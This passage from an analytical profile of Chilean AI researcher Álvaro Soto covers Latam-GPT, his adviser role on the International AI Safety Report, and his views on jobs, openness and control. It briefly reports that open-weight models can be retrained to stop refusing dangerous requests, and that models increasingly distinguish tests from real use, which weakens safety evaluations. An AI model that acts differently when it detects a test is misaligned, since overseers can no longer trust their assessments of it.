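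The partners began by collecting and cleaning regional text, and CENIA trained early versions on its own two servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. It spent about $40,000 on equipment that let the servers train a single model together. CENIA valued the experience more than the extra speed, because it and the Universidad de Tarapacá, in northern Chile, were planning a $10 million computing center with about 200 newer GPUs.

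CENIA expected this center to produce models with more than "100 *billones*" parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. In Spanish that means 100 trillion, far too many for 200 GPUs, so the writer almost certainly meant 100 billion. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* gives the actual model's size as around 50 billion parameters.

Its training data contains more than 300 billion tokens in Spanish and Portuguese. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, usually a short word or part of a longer one. Brookings describes the collection as over eight terabytes of text, which at four or five bytes per token would be between 1.6 and 2 trillion tokens, at least five times the other figure. The larger figure may refer to the raw text before the partners removed duplicates and poor material, or the two figures may come from different stages of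 the project. Brookings still judged that the model had markedly less data than the large global models.

Part of the reason is that many countries in the region have no specific legal rules on text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text. The project therefore relied on agreements with institutions willing to share their material. This is more careful than copying whatever is online, but it limits the amount of data.

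El Cronista's *El proyecto que busca poner a América Latina en el mapa* reported that the project had more than 30 partner institutions and was due to launch in June 2025. It launched eight months late, on February 10, 2026, with President Gabriel Boric present. By October 2026 it had about 60 partner institutions in 15 countries.

Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT* (2026) called Latam GPT the first large language model developed in Latin America. The word "large" matters because CENIA researchers had already presented two small Spanish models, ALBETO and DistilBETO, in 2022.

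The amount of regional text is weak evidence of how well the model works. A fair test would ask Latam-GPT and a leading general model the same questions about, for example, Chilean labor law or Peruvian slang. Large general models are trained on so much text that they may answer questions about Latin America more accurately, even if the region makes up only a small share of that text. Without published results from such a comparison, Latam-GPT's main advantage remains unproven.

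In October 2026 Microsoft and CENIA signed a two-year memorandum to support Latam-GPT. Microsoft will provide $250,000 in credits for Azure, its cloud computing service, until February 2027, as well as technical help and joint research. The credits are modest for a project of this size; CENIA had paid $184,365 for a single AI server two years earlier. TeleSemana (2026) pointed out that the memorandum does not specify the terms on which others may use, change or redistribute the model, which its developers describe as open. TeleSemana also described Latam-GPT as a foundation for later applications, not yet a finished product.

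In *La receta para una inteligencia artificial con sabor latinoamericano*, written for the digital rights group Access Now, Giandana Gigena (2026) used the launch to ask what the region's technology priorities should be. Brookings asked whether a region that has long imported its technology can now create it, and whether it should "build or borrow". The 2026 edition of ILIA indirectly addresses these questions, arguing that no country in the region can become self-sufficient in AI alone, so they should create shared public goods such as Latam-GPT.

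That is a good argument for sharing the work, but it doesn't show whether this model is worth the money. Sharing the work also doesn't remove the dependence on foreign technology, since Latam-GPT already runs on Microsoft's cloud and CENIA trained the early versions on American chips. The partners could move a model they control to another provider, which they could not do with ChatGPT, but whether anyone else could move it depends on the license.

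Soto's role in Latam-GPT is mainly institutional. He directs CENIA, which brings the partners together, and he has argued publicly for regional collaboration and openness. Teams at dozens of institutions produced the data and the model, and his position alone is not evidence that he designed or trained any of it.

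## The International AI Safety Report and his stated views on AI

Soto has been a Senior Adviser to the International AI Safety Report since its first publication, in May 2024. The project grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The report covers the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task) and ways to reduce those risks, but makes no policy recommendations. The British government chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as Chair. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio named the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, as the inspiration for the project.

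### The adviser's role

Bengio's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024) lists Soto among 26 Senior Advisers. He must have joined between the Bletchley summit and the report's publication, probably in early 2024, since the project's rules came out on February 1.

Soto is also listed as a Senior Adviser in the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published in January 2025. He has the same role in the two shorter updates that followed, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) in October and Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2025) in November, and in the second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), published in February 2026.

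The group grew from 26 members to 32 for the first full edition, then shrank to 23 for the updates and had 24 for the second full edition. Soto was one of only 16 original members still in it in February 2026. Some of the other advisers are much better known, such as the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Soto and Teresa Ludermir, of the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, are the only advisers from Latin American institutions on any of the five lists.

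All five give Soto's affiliation as PUC and leave out CENIA. He doesn't represent Chile. Governments and international bodies nominate the members of a separate Expert Advisory Panel, and Chile's nominee was Raquel Pezoa of the Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María, one of CENIA's founding universities. The interim edition, the January 2025 edition and the British government's July 2025 panel list, also titled *International AI Safety Report*, all name her. The 2026 edition names the countries but not their nominees, so Chile may have replaced her since. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists another Chilean, Loreto Bravo, as a member of the UN's own AI panel, which is a different project.

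PUC's engineering school lists the January 2025 edition among its publications as Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2025), with Soto among dozens of contributors. The school files it under "other", and the abstract on the page is from a later update. The project's rules give advisers shared credit as contributors, so the listing does not make the Report a paper that Soto wrote.

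### Who decides the text

The 2026 edition went through four steps:

1. A team of more than 30 people wrote the drafts, led by Bengio, two lead writers and the chapter leads.
2. Outside specialists commented on early drafts.
3. The Panel, the Senior Advisers and reviewers from companies and civil society groups read a combined draft.
4. The writers and Bengio considered the comments and made changes "where appropriate".

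The Senior Advisers therefore saw a text that specialists had already worked on. Their role may have been larger at the start. Under the rules for the first report, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), their job was to give the writing group "direction, advice, and support".

Even then, the advisers had no control over the result. Bengio appointed them and the writers, and he had the final decision on scope and content, down to the wording. Panel members who still disagreed with a near-final draft could have their views noted in a footnote or appendix, but the rules gave the advisers no such option. Those rules covered only the interim and first full editions. However, Bengio also had ultimate responsibility for the 2026 edition, and its account of the process mentions no vote or sign-off by the advisers.

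The first two editions carry a disclaimer that the text "does not represent the views of" any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups. By November 2025, the wording had softened to "does not necessarily represent". The contributors to the first two editions also wrote that they still disagreed on several minor and major questions.

The Report's findings therefore can't be attributed to Soto. He may agree with nearly all of them, and his staying through five publications suggests that he thinks the project is worthwhile. But his name on the list doesn't show what he thinks about specific topics such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. His interviews are better evidence of his views, but there are only a few, and some are available mainly as summaries.

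### Automation and jobs

In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, the newspaper La Tercera asked Soto and other experts whether AI would become more intelligent than people. According to CENIA, he said that automating some tasks "shows, more than a replacement, an empowerment". He gave the example of the Zippedi robot, which he said checks more products in a night than any person could. The example suits his argument because few stores would pay people to check every shelf every night, although Zippedi also advertises the robot as a way to save labor.

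Soto also said that movies had shaped what people expect of AI, and that technology that advanced did not exist. When the paper asked whether AI would ever surpass human beings, he did not answer yes or no. He said that AI should be available to many people, not just a few, and that the public needed training because people could also use AI maliciously.

By late 2025 he sounded more worried. RedCLARA, the association of Latin American research networks, interviewed him before its November conference for *Álvaro Soto, CENIA*. He called labor market disruption one of his main concerns. "Today, we have what I call 'cognitive tractors'," he said. Tractors replaced hoes and rakes and made farming more efficient, and he sees AI doing the same for mental tasks. The key question for him is how to make the change benefit society as a whole instead of a select few.

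This doesn't contradict what he said in 2022. A tractor empowers the farmer who drives it, but it also reduces the number of people a farm needs, which Soto's comparison with hoes and rakes leaves out. Between the two interviews, his emphasis moved from how better tools help workers to who gets the gains, and the release of ChatGPT in that period is a likely reason.

The 2026 Report contains evidence that helps test the comparison. When a tool lets each worker produce more, an employer can sell more or employ fewer people. If demand grows enough, employment can hold steady or rise. The report cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and total employment. Other studies found losses in particular groups. Employment of younger Americans fell in the jobs most exposed to AI, while that of older workers in those jobs held steady or rose. On one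 online platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%.

The effect on workers also depends on which part of a job the machine takes over. If AI does the expert tasks, more people can do the job, but it pays less. If AI does the simple tasks, the remaining work needs more skill and pays better, but employs fewer people. Tractors mostly took over heavy, routine work, while AI can take over expert or simple tasks, so farm history is a limited guide to how AI will affect jobs.

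Soto's concern about a select few has some support. Bengio and colleagues write that AI may shift income from workers to company owners, and that rich countries will probably benefit sooner. They cite estimates that the effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries, and that about 40% of jobs in emerging economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 60% in advanced ones. In much of Latin America, probably less than 10% of the population was using AI when they wrote. Both the disruption and the gains may therefore reach many of Chile's neighbors later than the United States.

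On 24 December 2025, TVN published an interview with Soto, headlined with his remark that using AI in a virtuous way "is a challenge". He had told RedCLARA that by "virtuous" he meant AI that improves and empowers society and always serves people. Few would object to that aim, so it is hard to derive any policy from it. The interview is part of a series that TVN produces with CENIA as its editorial partner, so Soto was unlikely to face hostile questions.

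### Openness as a regional model

Soto's most specific proposal in the RedCLARA interview was that Latin America approach AI through collaboration and open sharing. He said the United States, by contrast, protects and encourages its big technology companies. He described China as combining state protection with wide access to data and some open-source work, and Europe as relying on regulation and "AI factories".

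He argued that AI has grown so quickly over the past two decades largely because technology and data became widely accessible, and mentioned PyTorch and TensorFlow, free software from Meta and Google for building neural networks. He also argued that countries in the region should pool their machines and data and share what they learn, as the partners in Latam-GPT are trying to do, because large models need more computing power than any one country there can provide. It helps that these countries have languages, history and many problems in common.

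The history is accurate but incomplete. Latin American researchers have had PyTorch and TensorFlow for as long as everyone else, yet Soto says in the same interview that the gap with Europe, Asia and North America is widening. He blames a lack of urgency and national strategies without the money to carry them out. If he is right, openness alone won't close the gap. The cost argument is stronger because pooling addresses the shortage directly, provided somebody pays for the computers.

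Sharing software tools is also different from sharing a finished model. PyTorch can't generate text until someone uses it to train a model. An open-weight model is already trained, and its developer lets anyone download the weights, which are the numbers that determine its output.

Some of the benefits of open weights that Bengio and colleagues describe fit Soto's case well. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so open weights let poorer regions study and adapt systems they could not have built. A local team can adjust a model to a minority language or to legal drafting, and can run it on its own computers without sending sensitive data to a foreign company.

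The same freedom helps people who want to do harm. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse and fix a flaw for every user at once. With open weights, a user can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer has no reliable way to detect this and cannot recall the copies. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

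One way to judge a release is by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Publishing Latam-GPT's weights would probably add little marginal risk. Strong open models are already free to download, and Bengio and colleagues put the best of them less than a year behind the leading closed models. Most criminals would have little reason to prefer a smaller regional one. Fraud could be an exception, because a model with a good command of Chilean or Peruvian Spanish might write more convincing scam messages, though the large models may already be good enough.

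Soto's proposal goes beyond one model. A region that adopts openness as its general approach will face the same decision again with more capable systems, and Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up. Developers can reduce the risk before they release a model. In research cited in the 2026 Report, removing harmful material from the training data protected a model against later tampering ten times as well as defenses added after training, though filtering can also remove some of the model's useful abilities. Latam-GPT's partners gather and clean much of their own data, so they are well placed to try filtering. They could also give outside auditors access first, or release a model to small groups before everyone else.

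Soto did not talk to RedCLARA about the misuse of open models. He came closest to addressing it in 2022, when he said the public needs training because people can use AI maliciously. Such training may help someone recognize a fake message, but it doesn't stop a criminal from retraining a model. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well public education and similar measures work against harm from AI.

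### Control and regulation

In the same 2025 interview, Soto responded to a remark about opposition to AI by calling people's concerns legitimate and saying, "We must keep technology under control." He added that technology is a means to an end and that AI must serve humanity. He was using "control" in the everyday sense, meaning that people decide what AI is for and manage its effects.

AI safety researchers usually use "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean AI systems acting outside anyone's control. The 2026 Report treats it as a risk from malfunctions, separate from deliberate misuse and from wider effects such as job losses. A person could worry a great deal about jobs and think loss of control very unlikely, or the reverse. Soto's remark is compatible with either position, so it doesn't show whether he shares the concern about loss of control.

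His view of regulation is also hard to establish. Soto has testified to the Senate on a bill to regulate AI, but it is unclear whether he supports it. *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (Gutiérrez and Hurtado, 2026) describes Chile's general AI bill as inspired by the European Union's AI Act. In the RedCLARA interview, Soto associated regulation with Europe and proposed something else for Latin America, which might suggest reservations. But he also mentioned regulation, without criticizing it, as part of the governance that ILIA measures, and said that AI can have negative consequences if people manage it badly.

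Rodrigo Durán, CENIA's general manager, told Ferraro in September 2026 that AI carries no risk in itself and that the threat comes from people using it irresponsibly. Soto may not share this view.

### Forecasts from 2026

In June 2026, Soto told Silva that the world would change in the next five years. According to Silva's summary of the interview, Soto predicts that household robots will arrive within that time and that the effect on jobs will differ from what companies promise, and he does not rule out that machines will develop self-awareness.

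The first would mean household robots by about the middle of 2031. Robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale for more than twenty years, so he presumably meant machines that can do various chores. Soto has worked on indoor robots since 2002 and knows the difficulties better than most forecasters. He also co-founded a robot company, which gives him a reason to be optimistic.

A useful home robot would have to do much more than Zippedi's own robots, which work in level aisles and leave people to handle the goods. A home may have stairs, cables and toys on the floor, and the robot would have to pick things up without breaking them. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that general-purpose AI still struggled to reason about physical space and to recover from basic errors in long tasks. Both abilities matter for clearing a table, though AI has been improving fast enough that five years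 could be plenty. The forecast is also loose enough that a few expensive machines in wealthy homes might make it true.

The forecast about jobs is even harder to check, because companies have promised different things. Some advertise higher productivity and new kinds of work, while some executives predict very large job losses. Soto's tractor comparison could mean that he expects less disruption than those executives do, or smaller benefits than companies advertise.

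Soto declined to rule out self-awareness in machines, which is much weaker than predicting it. His position is still striking, because he puts "intelligent" in quotation marks when he writes about machines and in 2022 blamed movies for people's expectations. He may have changed his mind, or he may think that machines are foolish now but need not stay that way.

Much depends on what he means by "self-awareness." It can mean that a system has accurate information about itself and its situation, which researchers can test. AI models already have some of this. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish a test from real use more often, which makes safety tests less reliable. Self-awareness can also mean that a machine has experiences of its own, but there is no agreed test for that.
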